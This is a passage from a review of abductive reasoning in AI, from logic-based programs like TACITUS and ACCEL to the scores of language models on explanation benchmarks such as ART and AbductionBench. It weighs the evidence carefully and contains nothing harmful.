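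Programs that used pattern matching still had to determine which descriptions referred to the same thing. In one article, FASTUS found an attack that an attorney general's driver had survived and an attack on the home of a man named Merino. It merged the two attacks and identified Merino as the driver. Merino was the vice president-elect, and FASTUS had the information that a vice president-elect and a driver must be different people, but it stored his title in a table that its consistency check didn't use.

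Hobbs and colleagues distinguish extracting information from understanding a text. Only about 10% of the text in these articles was relevant to the forms, and the writer's goals didn't matter. A program that explains every sentence therefore works mostly on text that doesn't affect its score. SRI's switch is good evidence that abduction was an inefficient way to fill in forms in 1991, but much weaker evidence about texts whose readers need the parts that the forms left out.

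### Fifty stories and fifty patients

Ng and Mooney tested abduction more broadly in 1992. Their program ACCEL worked out the plans of characters in 50 short stories and diagnosed 50 real patients with brain damage from strokes. It also diagnosed faults in a logic circuit, a temperature controller and a model of how the kidneys regulate water. One algorithm handled all these problems, with different axioms for each. According to the University of Texas at Austin, storing partial explanations for reuse made ACCEL more than ten times faster in various domains.

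On the stories, choosing the most coherent explanation worked better than choosing the one with the fewest assumptions. This supports Ng and Mooney's claim that readers expect neighbouring sentences to be connected. Medicine has no obvious equivalent, because nobody chooses a patient's symptoms to fit together. A general abductive algorithm may therefore still need a different way of choosing explanations for each kind of task.

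Mooney's group at the University of Texas at Austin later compared deduction and abduction as ways to construct a Bayesian network. Bayesian logic programs build their networks by deduction, which the group found ineffective for recognising plans. Deduction would need the person's plan as a premise, but the plan is usually what the program has to find out. The group instead built the network by abduction, working back from the observed actions to possible plans, and then had the program learn the network's probabilities from data. This method keeps the ranking by probability that Charniak and Goldman wanted.

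### Does one text follow from another?

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether a reader of one text would conclude that a second text is true. It allows a more direct comparison of deduction and abduction because programs using each entered the first large evaluation, in 2004–05. The test set had 800 pairs of short texts, and guessing would get half right.

Bos and Markert used deduction in *Combining Shallow and Deep NLP Methods for Recognizing Textual Entailment*. Their program translated both texts in each pair into first-order logic and gave them to a theorem prover, along with background knowledge from the dictionary database WordNet, the CIA's factbook and some general axioms. It could translate and search 774 of the 800 pairs. It found proofs for only 30 of these, or about 4%, and 23 were right according to the official answers. The test contained about 400 true entailments,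 so the prover found roughly one in seventeen.

Most of the correct proofs relied on grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Only six used background knowledge. Bos and Markert attribute the small number of proofs mostly to missing knowledge. This explanation seems right, because the parser and the prover ran on nearly every pair.

The seven wrong proofs are more surprising, because a deductive proof is supposed to guarantee its conclusion. These are four of them:

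| First text | What the program "proved" |
|---|---|
| Martin Van Buren, the first US president who was a native citizen, was born in Kinderhook | The first US president was born in Kinderhook |
| Lyon is the gastronomic capital of France | Lyon is the capital of France |
| Einstein was invited to be president of Israel | Einstein was president of Israel |
| US presence puts Qatar in a delicate spot | Qatar is located in a delicate spot |

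In each of these cases, the prover reasoned correctly from faulty formulas or axioms, such as a rule that whatever is "in" something is located there. For the Lyon example, Bos and Markert suggest adding that Paris is the capital of France and that a country has at most one capital. Extra premises can't remove a deductive conclusion, so these additions would only show that something was wrong. To fix the proof itself, the program would need a logical form in which a gastronomic capital isn't a kind of capital.

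Because the prover usually found no proof, the full program also used softer evidence. It measured how many words the texts shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another program built a small imaginary situation in which the first text was true, and then one in which both were true. If the second situation was hardly any larger, the second text added little and probably followed from the first. This comparison comes close to measuring how much a reader would have to assume. Using all the evidence, the program answered 56.25% of the pairs correctly. Word overlap alone got 55.5%, so adding logic gained six correct answers out of 800 pairs.

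Rajat Raina, Andrew Ng and Christopher Manning (2005) instead let the prover make assumptions, each with a penalty. (Andrew Ng is not the Ng who built ACCEL.) Their program looked for the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that would let it derive the second text from the first, and answered "yes" if that total was low enough. It learned the penalties from examples, using features such as how closely two words are related in WordNet.

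One of the official test pairs shows why this could help. In the first text, Yasir Arafat "has agreed to appoint" a loyalist as interior minister, and in the second he nominated one. Strictly, the second doesn't follow, because he might have agreed and then done nothing, but the official answer is "yes" because most readers would draw the conclusion. A prover with learned costs can assign a low cost to the assumption that agreeing to appoint someone amounts to nominating them. A deductive prover gets the official answer only if its axioms or formulas ignore the difference. Bos and Markert's program found a proof, partly because it ignored tense.

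The two programs compare as follows:

| | Bos and Markert | Raina, Ng and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| When a premise is missing | No proof, so other evidence decides | The prover assumes the premise at a learned cost |
| Pairs answered correctly | 56.25% | About 55% to 57%, depending on the version |
| Confidence-weighted score | 0.593 | The highest in the evaluation |

The confidence-weighted score is higher when a program's correct answers are the ones it ranks as most certain. The evaluators ranked a program's answers by confidence, calculated the share of correct answers among the first one, the first two and so on, and averaged those shares. Suppose a program gives four answers and gets one wrong. Its score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.94, if the wrong answer is ranked last, but only 0.48 if the wrong answer is ranked first.

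On this evidence, abduction was hardly any better than deduction at deciding whether one text followed from another, but it gave a better indication of which decisions to trust. That makes sense because an assumption cost gives every pair a degree of confidence, while a prover either finds a proof or doesn't. But the programs also differed in their parsers and in what they learned from, so abduction may not explain all of the difference. A better experiment would run one program on the same formulas and knowledge, with and without assumptions allowed.

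Deductive provers improved later. Abzianidze's *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* describes LangPro, which reasons with formulas that closely resemble the original sentences. On another set of entailment problems, its accuracy was comparable to the best results of the time and its precision was almost perfect. Its judgements were reliable enough to reveal doubtful answers in the dataset. Deduction can be the better choice for tasks that seldom require unstated knowledge.

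### More axioms and faster search

If missing knowledge causes most failures, one remedy is to add a lot of it. In 2011, Ekaterina Ovchinnikova and colleagues drew axioms from WordNet and from FrameNet, a database that describes typical situations and the roles of the people and things in them. They used these axioms in Mini-TACITUS, a newer program for weighted abduction, and tested it on textual entailment. Because the axioms came from existing resources, nobody had chosen them to suit a particular sentence. But WordNet covers what words mean much better than what usually happens, so it would do little to explain why the police might ban a demonstration.

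A larger knowledge base also gives the program more to search through. The optimisation method that Inoue and Inui used for learning costs also speeds up this search. It is called integer linear programming, because the unknowns are whole numbers and the constraints are linear inequalities. Take the wet lawn and street, which cost $10 each to assume, and rain, which explains both for $12. Let *l*, *s* and *r* be 1 if the program assumes the wet lawn, the wet street or rain, and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to minimise

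10*l* + 10*s* + 12*r*

subject to *l* + *r* ≥ 1 and *s* + *r* ≥ 1. The inequalities require the program to account for each fact, either by assuming it or by assuming rain. The cheapest solution is *r* = 1, at $12. A constraint that rain and sunshine can't occur together becomes *r* + *u* ≤ 1, where *u* stands for sunshine.

Standard solvers for such problems avoid examining every combination. They temporarily allow fractions, which lets them quickly calculate the lowest cost that any completion of a partial choice could have. If that cost is above $12, the solver can discard all of those completions.

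*ILP-based Reasoning for Weighted Abduction* (Inoue and Inui, 2011) reports that, with a limit of ten minutes per story, Mini-TACITUS finished between 14 and 21 of Ng and Mooney's 50 stories, depending on the settings. The integer program finished all 50, taking less than a second per story on average. Finishing a story means completing the search for the best-scoring explanation, which may still be wrong. The integer program also limits the number of backward-chaining steps, so it can miss a better-scoring explanation that needs more of them.

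Merging accounts for most of the inequalities. If *x* is the same as *y*, and *y* is the same as *z*, then *x* must be the same as *z*, and the program needs inequalities to enforce this for every group of three. 100 things form 161,700 such groups. Inoue and Inui's 2012 version leaves these inequalities out at first, solves the smaller problem, and adds only the ones the solution violates. On a problem with over 300,000 axioms and 20 statements to explain, Mini-TACITUS took at least 30 minutes, a program based on Markov logic took seven minutes, and the integer program took 15.4 seconds. Adding inequalities only when necessary reduced this to 11.4 seconds.

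Saikko, Wallner and Järvisalo's related method can handle the harder kind of abduction that Eiter and Gottlob studied. It combines an integer programming solver with a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. To explain the wet lawn, the solver might start by proposing no assumptions. The tester finds a counterexample in which there is no rain, the sprinkler is off and the lawn is dry. Any explanation must therefore include rain or the sprinkler, so the solver adds that requirement and proposes the remaining set with the lowest total weight. The two programs repeat this until the tester can't find a counterexample.

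None of this changes the worst case, but it weakens the objection that abduction is too slow for real texts. A modern solver might well eliminate many of TACITUS's 28 time-outs, but it wouldn't fix the 63 mistakes caused by missing axioms, because a faster search still can't use axioms the program lacks.

### Why did the triangle leave?

Andrew Gordon's experiments show how abduction performs when the program has the knowledge it needs. They are based on a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, in which two triangles and a circle move around a box with a door. Viewers readily describe the shapes as chasing, fighting and hiding. Gordon's test, Triangle-COPA, has 100 questions about similar scenes, each with two possible answers. In one question, a circle and a triangle argue inside a house, the circle hits the triangle, and the triangle runs out.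 The program must decide whether the triangle is afraid of another attack or wants the circle to come outside and fight.

Gordon wrote axioms about actions, emotions and social relationships, each with an et cetera condition like those of Hobbs and colleagues, but with a probability instead of a cost. The program chains backward from what the shapes do and multiplies the probabilities of everything it assumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear has a probability of 0.1 and makes the triangle leave half the time. The product is 0.05. If wanting to fight outside has a probability of 0.02 and makes the triangle leave 30% of the time, the product is 0.006, so the program chooses fear.

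In 2016, Gordon reported that this method answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly; guessing would get about 50 right. This is far better than any of the entailment programs did, but the task removes two of their main difficulties. The scenes are already in logical form, so the program can't misread a sentence, and Gordon wrote the axioms specifically for this small world. The result is good evidence that backward chaining and probabilities can select sensible explanations when given suitable axioms, but it doesn't show that anyone could write such axioms for the range of subjects in a newspaper.

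Longer scenes still make the search difficult. To interpret the original film, Gordon later had the program process a few events at a time and keep only the best explanations so far. This is faster, but the program can discard an explanation that a later event would have supported.

### Letting a language model write the axioms

Language models are now another source of axioms. In Logic-LM (2023), an early system combining a language model with a logic solver, Liangming Pan and colleagues had the model translate a problem into logic and the solver deduce the answer. If the solver rejected a formula, the model used the error message to revise it. This method suits puzzles that state all their premises. For ordinary texts, the language model would also have to supply the premises the writer left out.

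A language model could easily supply the fact that "bishop" is a profession, which TACITUS lacked, and probably most of the other 48 simple axioms it was missing. It might also help with wrong mergers by supplying axioms about which descriptions can't apply to the same person. But eight of TACITUS's mistakes came from axioms that were too broad, and a model that writes thousands of axioms can write many of that kind.

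A solver can check that the model's axioms and assumptions entail the text and are consistent with each other and the rest of the theory, but it can't check whether they are true. If a language model wrote the axiom that anything "in" a place is located there, the solver would again prove that Qatar is located in a delicate spot. A mistranslation such as the one about the capital of France would also pass. But the proof lists every axiom it uses, so a person can look for the false one, which is much harder with an interpretation that comes without a proof.

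A language model that has already read the text can do what Hobbs could with his convenient axioms: choose an interpretation first and then write whatever rules lead to it, in which case the proof adds little support. One way to test for this would be to have the model write rules for the version of Hobbs's police and women example in which "they" feared violence, then give the solver those rules with the version in which "they" advocated it, without letting the model add anything. Rules that describe how police and demonstrators behave should identify "they" as the women in the second version, while rules written only to justify the first answer probably wouldn't.

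## How language models do on explanation tests

A language model can also explain a text directly in ordinary English, without writing rules or using a solver. Its explanation comes without a proof, so researchers need another way to tell whether it is good. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known test for this, ART, in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*.

### Filling the gap in a story

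Each ART item gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the model has to work out what happened in between. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, reprints this one:

- Beginning: Alec works at the renaissance fair.
- End: They had to make it seem like part of the act.
- Option A: Alec jumped up in front of everyone.
- Option B: Alec's phone started ringing during a performance.

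The official answer is B. A ringing phone would spoil a show about the distant past, so the performers would have to disguise it. ART has two tasks. In hypothesis selection, the model chooses between two options. In hypothesis generation, it sees only the beginning and the end and writes its own explanation.

Bhagavatula and colleagues describe the choice using Bayes' rule. If O₁ is the beginning, O₂ the end and *h* an explanation, then

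P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

The term P(O₂ | h, O₁) matters because an explanation may work only given how the story began. In their example, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude or the store had only corn tortillas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these explanations have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1. A rude cashier frustrates half of all shoppers, so the first explanation scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Finding only corn tortillas frustrates perhaps one shopper in a hundred, so a model that leaves out why Carl came gives the second explanation 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and selects the rude cashier. But finding only corn tortillas would frustrate nine in ten of those who came for flour tortillas, so a model that includes Carl's reason gives the second explanation 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and selects it instead.

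### How much the wrong options give away

To create the options, Bhagavatula and colleagues paid people online to write plausible middle sentences. Other people then changed a few words in each sentence to make it implausible. People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave patterns in their wording, and a model can learn these patterns without understanding the story.

Bhagavatula and colleagues therefore collected several good and bad options for each story and filtered them in 50 rounds. In each round, they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. When BERT answered an item correctly, the filter often replaced the options with a pair that was harder for BERT to tell apart. The filtering lowered BERT's accuracy from over 88% to about 69%.

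They also tested BERT with parts of the story missing:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The options only | 59.5% |
| The options and the beginning | 63.5% |
| The options and the end | 66.6% |
| Everything, with beginning and end considered separately | 68.9% |
| Everything, with beginning and end considered together | 68.6% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the filter left some cues in. BERT also did nearly as well without the beginning of the story as with it, which means most of its success didn't depend on connecting the two observations. Considering the observations together gave no advantage, partly because the filter used this version of BERT to find hard options. When the filter used a different model, considering them together raised BERT's accuracy from 65.3% to 72.0%.

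Many of the items don't require a close comparison either. In a sample of 1,000, human judges found that 78% of the wrong options clashed with either the beginning or the end of the story. The other 22% made a coherent story but a less plausible one than the right option did, and BERT did worst on these.

People got 91.4% of the items right by majority vote. On the writing task, human judges accepted 96% of the explanations written by people but only 45% of those from the best model, which was based on GPT-2.

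### Scores in 2026

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 50 items from each of 27 datasets, including ART. The models were small and mid-range, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, so the results don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. On ART's choosing task, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0%. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

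Both scores are above the 91.4% for people, but 50 items are too few to show whether the models are better than people. A model that gets 47 of 50 right could have a true accuracy of about 84% to 98%. Salimi and colleagues report narrower margins because theirs reflect only how much a model's answers to the same 50 items varied.

The human score also depends on whether people are scored individually or by majority vote. Arthur gave 160 ART items to 120 people, who were right 78.8% of the time on average, and to eight models, which scored between 82.5% and 89.4%. Arthur had asked people to answer quickly and had chosen items whose options were almost equal in length, which may explain some of the difference from 91.4%, but voting alone could explain much of it. If three people are each right 78.8% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 88% of the time. These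 models therefore do better than the average person answering quickly and about as well as a small group that votes.

ART has been public for years, and Arthur can't rule out that the models saw the items during training. But Arthur argues against simple memorisation, because the items that models tended to fail were also harder for people. People got only 48.7% right on items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models got right. However, if people do no better than chance on an item, its official answer may be debatable.

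*How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) raises a related concern, that ART's explanations rely on unstated assumptions. In one item, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess. The best explanation is that a thief broke into the house through the window, but this works only if "the house" is Jenny's. This is a weak objection to that item, because an abductive reader is supposed to make such assumptions, and Hobbs's program would treat the two houses as the same one. The concern is better taken as a reason to expect disagreement about harder items, where people may make different assumptions.

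### Choosing an explanation and writing one

In Salimi and colleagues' tests on ART, the average score falls from 84.5% for choosing an explanation to 38.2% for writing one. They conclude that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. That is probably true, but the scoring exaggerates the difference.

Part of the difference comes from guessing. A model that reliably answered 69% of the items correctly and guessed on the rest would also get about 84.5%. The difference also depends on how the written explanations were scored. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each one was equivalent to a single reference explanation. ART's own training data has an average of four plausible explanations per story, so a good explanation can easily differ from the reference. Bhagavatula and colleagues had instead asked people whether a written explanation accounted for the observations,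 so their 45% for GPT-2 isn't comparable with the 38.2%.

Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand but did not report how often it agreed with people. An easy test would be to give the judge the other explanations that people wrote for each story in ART. If it rejected half of those, people would score only 50% by the same measure, and 38.2% would be a much better result than it seems.

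The average also falls on e-CARE, a dataset about causes and effects, from 82.8% for choosing to 47.5% for writing. *Less Likely Brainstorming* (2023) describes each item as having a premise, a likely and a less likely hypothesis, and a general explanation of why the likely one holds. In the published writing task, the model is given the cause and the effect and has to explain the link between them. This resembles the spray can experiment, where readers had to find the rule that made a stated reason work. The two e-CARE tasks are therefore different, and the drop between them is weak evidence of whether the same explanation is harder to write than to recognise.

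In UNcommonsense, models write explanations for unusual situations. They averaged 60.7%, and GPT-5.6-Luna got 78.7%. The average on ART was 38.2%, even though its everyday stories might seem easier to explain, so it is clearly risky to compare scores for written explanations across datasets.

Salimi and colleagues also changed the choosing task by telling models that more than one option might be right. Every model did worse, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 27.7 for the smallest. When exactly one option is right, a model only has to decide which is better. When more than one might be, it also has to decide whether the other option is good enough to accept, much as Lipton required the best explanation to be good enough. Some of the correct choices on the original task must have come from models that couldn't reliably make this second decision.

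### Murderers, diagnoses and a system that writes nothing

True Detective uses longer texts, mystery stories with several suspects. In one, a salesman sees a customer named Louis return to his dressing room at 10:36. Justin Tanner enters the fitting room at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04 without buying anything. At 11:10 the salesman finds Louis dead. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that Justin was "a likely suspect" but gave Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting room before 10:36, as its answer.

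Salimi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in a murder story from another dataset, MuSR. Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly named Clara as the murderer, although the last step of its reasoning was about the other suspect, Homer. With only two suspects, a guess would be right half the time. According to the question in this case, the murderer is the suspect with the means, the motive and the opportunity, so the answer follows by deduction once a reader has found out which suspect has all three. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of how to train models for abduction, nevertheless treats MuSR's murder stories as an abductive test.

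Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a decision system from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev is not a language model. It returns a choice and a set of probabilities and writes no explanation, and the company has not published its design. It did well when the evidence was short and much less well when it was long:

| Test | Jev | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| ART: choose between two explanations | 86.7% | 94.0% |
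| True Detective: choose the culprit | 36.0% | 73.3% |
| DiagnosisArena: choose a diagnosis for a detailed case | 50.7% | 74.7% |

On e-CARE, Jev got 88.0%, and only two of the sixteen language model scores were higher. A system can therefore do well on ART and e-CARE without producing an explanation. Jev may still compare explanations internally, but nobody outside the company can check because its design is secret. Still, its results suggest that mysteries and medical cases are better tests of whether a system can combine many pieces of evidence.

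Some of the medical tests are not multiple choice. In MedCaseReasoning, the model reads a case report and names the disease. GPT-5.6-Luna was right 62% of the time, or 66% when it reasoned in writing first. In other tests, the model must get the evidence by questioning a simulated patient or examiner. The best scores on three of these were 40%, 44% and 58%. Having to ask for evidence probably makes diagnosis harder, but these tests also used different cases. On a fourth test, DDXPlus, one of the smallest models came first with 44%, another sign that 50 cases are too few for a reliable ranking.

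### Longer reasoning, better questions and second thoughts

Salimi and colleagues ran most of the tests twice with the same models and items, once asking only for an answer and once also asking for written reasoning, which let them test the effect of the instruction. Asking for reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. On NeuLR, which uses abstract facts and rules, the small model Gemma-4-E4B rose from 30.0% to 64.0%. On another logic dataset, UniADILR, it fell from 40.0% to 2.7%. UniADILR's scoring program accepted only exact matches, so the model may have lost some of those points through wording. But reasoning also lowered scores on some tests that were scored more flexibly, such as UNcommonsense, where the larger Gemma-4-31B fell from 66.0% to 58.0%.

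Within each dataset, longer written reasoning went with lower accuracy. On short texts, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. This is only a correlation, and hard items could explain it, because a model may write more about them and also be more likely to get them wrong. Arthur's results support that explanation. All eight models wrote more about the items that people took longer to answer, even after Arthur allowed for text length.

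Arthur also ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at low and high reasoning effort. On the 52 items that people found hardest, a third of the total, high effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2%. This is a small test of a single model, but it is better evidence than the correlation about what extra reasoning does, because it varied the amount of reasoning directly.

The finding about first questions is also a correlation. When a model had to gather its own evidence, its first question or action was relevant to the right answer in only 35% of cases. Models got the answer right 39.7% of the time after a relevant start, compared with 16.6% after an irrelevant one. A model that already suspects the right disease will tend to ask about it, so a relevant first question may result from understanding the case rather than cause the success. Researchers could test this by giving every model the same first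 question and its answer, relevant in half of the cases and irrelevant in the other half.

The share of relevant actions also fell as the questioning went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Some of this decline must be because easy cases end early, leaving mostly hard ones at the later steps.

New evidence can overturn an abductive conclusion, so a good reasoner should sometimes change its answer. Salimi and colleagues tested this with AthenaBench, where the task is to name the group behind a cyberattack. The model received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and gave an answer after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

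This is a direct count of what the models did, not a correlation. Salimi and colleagues interpret it as anchoring, meaning that the models stuck to an explanation they had formed too early. The models did keep many wrong answers, since about 80% of the runs ended with the wrong group, but they may not have known enough about the right group to recognise it from any amount of evidence. Giving them all the evidence at once would help separate these explanations. If accuracy then rose well above the final step-by-step scores, anchoring would be the more likely cause.

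### Explanations in unfamiliar worlds

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a more general reason to distrust high scores. It argues that the output of language models looks like abduction because they learned from explanations people wrote. A model trained on text that often pairs "smoke" with "fire" can name fire as the cause of smoke without inferring that anything is burning. ART can't show whether a model is making that inference, because its everyday stories are full of such familiar pairs, so tests that use unfamiliar rules are more informative.

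*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents such a test, called Elenchos. The model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a small language for defining and applying functions), and a second version whose rules may differ. It has to work out whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

A faulty calculator shows why the second part is harder. Suppose it returns 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, when the answer should be 14. It might be adding before it multiplies, or working strictly from left to right. The user can find out by entering 2 × 3 + 4, which gives 14 if the calculator adds first and 10 if it works from left to right.

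In ordinary abduction tests, the model is given a surprising observation and only has to explain it. Elenchos, by Steiglechner and colleagues, tests noticing and explaining separately. Models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Steiglechner and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that more reasoning brings only modest improvements.

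### Do models prefer simpler explanations?

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find a correct explanation and whether they find the simplest one. They used invented categories such as "wumpus" so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge of real animals. The hypotheses included general rules as well as particular facts, so the test covered induction as well as abduction.

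Their measure is easier to follow with real animals. Suppose that a model knows that rats and squirrels are rodents, and has to explain why two particular rats and a squirrel are mammals. The simplest hypothesis is that all rodents are mammals. It is also possible to explain the observations with two narrower rules, that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are. Sun and Saparov score a set of hypotheses H against the simplest set H* as follows:

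q(H) = (average number of times the proofs use each hypothesis in H) / (the same average for H*)

The score is 0 if H leaves any observation unexplained. The proofs use the rodent rule three times, the rat rule twice and the squirrel rule once. The two narrower rules average 1.5 uses, so their score is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3. In the simplest worlds, with one hypothesis to find, all seven found the simplest explanation more than 80% of the time. This counts against the view that models only repeat familiar pairs, since no text about real animals could have supplied the answers. Accuracy fell sharply when the worlds had more levels of categories and several hypotheses to find. The models then often gave hypotheses that explained everything but were not the simplest.

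Preferring the narrower rules isn't necessarily poor reasoning. Sun and Saparov regard simpler hypotheses as more probable, but the rodent rule implies both narrower rules, so it can't be more probable than the two together. It also covers beavers, about which the model has no evidence. A reasoner who only wanted to avoid false beliefs could therefore reasonably prefer the narrower rules. The rodent rule is a better answer if the question is which statement the puzzle's designer removed, because the designer may be more likely to remove one rule than two.

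A LessWrong blog post, *Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias*, suggests that a model may not be weighing simplicity at all. It adapts Sun and Saparov's puzzles and compares accuracy when the best answer is one step away with accuracy when it is two steps away. For most models, the two accuracies added up to roughly 100%. A model that always generalised to the same level would produce this pattern, because it would be right only when that level was the best one. The study is small and informal, but the check is a good one, because a test made up mostly of the kind of puzzle such a model gets right would give it a high score even though it ignores the evidence.

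## Deduction and abduction compared in the same language models

A model that does badly on an explanation test may be bad at abduction in particular, or it may just be a weak reasoner. Giving the same model both deductive and abductive problems helps distinguish these two possibilities. Most studies that did this found that models made more mistakes on the abductive problems. It is much less clear how much of the difference comes from abduction itself, because the two sets of problems usually differ in other ways.

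### One pair of sentences, two questions

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) matched the deductive and abductive tasks most closely in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. They used Peirce's early account of abduction as a rearranged syllogism. If everything in a bag is white and these balls were in the bag, then the balls are white. Swapping the last two statements gives an abduction, in which everything in the bag is white and these balls are white, so perhaps they were in the bag.

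Abe and colleagues wrote 27 sets of terms like "balls", "white" and "in the bag", and put each set into eight patterns, which gave 216 pairs of sentences. They used every pair in both a deduction test and an abduction test. In the deduction test, the model chooses what follows from the two sentences. In the abduction test, it chooses what would explain the second sentence, given the first. The options are always a statement, its negation, and "neither".

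These are two of the pairs, in slightly simpler wording:

| Sentences | What follows? | What would explain the second sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the shop sells is waterproof. These shoes are waterproof. | Neither | The shop sells these shoes |
| The shop sells everything that is waterproof. These shoes are waterproof. | The shop sells these shoes | Neither |

In the first pair, the shoes could have come from somewhere else, so it doesn't follow that the shop sells them. But if the shop does sell them, they have to be waterproof. In the second pair, it follows that the shop sells them, but this doesn't explain why they are waterproof, since the shop may sell leaky shoes too.

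Four models took both tests, first without worked examples and then with eight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples | Abduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 31.0 | 46.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 | 72.2 | 41.7 | 95.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.2 | 37.0 | 84.7 | 75.5 |

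Every model did worse on abduction than on deduction. However, "neither" is the right answer to half the items in each test, so a program that always chose it would score 50%. Only one of the eight abduction scores and four of the deduction scores are higher than that.

The answer key can also be used to check whether a model distinguished the two questions. For every pair of sentences, "neither" is right in one test and wrong in the other, so if a model answered both tests identically, its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-3.5's scores add up to 65% without examples and 76% with them, and Llama 3 8B's totals are also below 100%, so these two models may not have treated the questions as different tasks. GPT-4's scores add up to 114% without examples and Llama 3 70B's add up to 160% with them, so these two did treat the questions differently.

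Without examples, GPT-4 never answered "neither" on the 108 items where neither statement was a good explanation. On 103 of them, it chose the statement that follows deductively, for example, that the shop sells the shoes in the second pair. This choice would make sense if the question were which statement is most likely to be true, because a statement that follows from the premises is certain. Abe and colleagues found that replacing the word "hypothesis" with "reason" had little effect.

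GPT-4 also had a habit that hurt its score more in the abduction test than in the deduction test. When either sentence contained "no" or "not", it chose the negated statement about 70% of the time in both tests. That answer was right for half of those items in the deduction test but only a sixth of them in the abduction test. Some of the 30-point difference between its scores may therefore come from this difference in the correct answers.

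The official answers count any statement that entails the observation as an explanation of it, which is debatable. Selling shoes doesn't make them waterproof, just as muddy boots don't make a lawn wet, so a careful reasoner might answer "neither" to the first pair too. But this can't explain much of GPT-4's low score, because it answered "neither" on only 9 of the 108 items where the official answer was one of the statements.

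Abe and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the world affect the models' answers. They labelled each item by whether its rule fits common sense. For example, "All people that had a fun time are smiling" is believable, and a rule that everything from a sweet restaurant is spicy is unbelievable. On abduction, all four models did better with believable rules, both with and without examples. Without examples, GPT-4 got 47.0% of abduction items right with believable rules and 34.8% with unbelievable ones, compared with 74.2% and 68.2% on deduction. Each group has only 66 items, so GPT-4's difference on abduction is eight items, but every abduction comparison went in the same direction. The labels apply only to the rules, so the experiment doesn't separately show whether believable conclusions affect the models' answers.

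The models could generate no more than ten tokens, or roughly seven words, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Abe and colleagues expected people to find abduction easier than deduction but didn't test any people.

### Claims that the evidence only partly covers

*Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) uses real claims instead of syllogisms. Its test, RECV, pairs 1,500 claims with evidence, and the model has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim. Nine PhD students labelled the pairs by the kind of reasoning they required, classing 1,333 as deductive and 167 as abductive.

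The table gives average error rates for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were tested with several kinds of prompt. For comparison, the last column shows the error rate of a program that gave the more common answer to every abductive pair.

| Source of the claims | Abductive pairs | Models' errors, deductive pairs | Models' errors, abductive pairs | Errors from always giving the more common answer, abductive pairs |
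|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 29 | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| Claims about climate | 102 | 16% | 49% | 14% |
| Rumours on social media | 36 | 20% | 45% | 39% |

The models made two to three times as many errors on the abductive pairs as on the deductive ones. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail" when the evidence requires abduction. But the climate results suggest that the models required stronger evidence than the annotators did to label a claim as supported. The official answer was "supports" for 88 of the 102 abductive pairs, so a program that always gave this answer would have been wrong 14% of the time, compared with 21% for the best model.

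In the paper's example of abduction, the claim is that changes in Pluto's climate over 14 years are probably seasonal. The evidence describes the seasons on Neptune and doesn't mention Pluto. The official answer is "supports", on the grounds that Pluto is near Neptune and probably has similar seasons. A human fact-checker could reasonably reply that this evidence doesn't settle the claim, but the test doesn't allow that answer.

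Asking for an explanation before the decision worsened the results on these climate pairs. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's error rate rose from 21% to 47%. Writing about the evidence may have made the gap in it more obvious. If so, the higher error rate would partly reflect caution.

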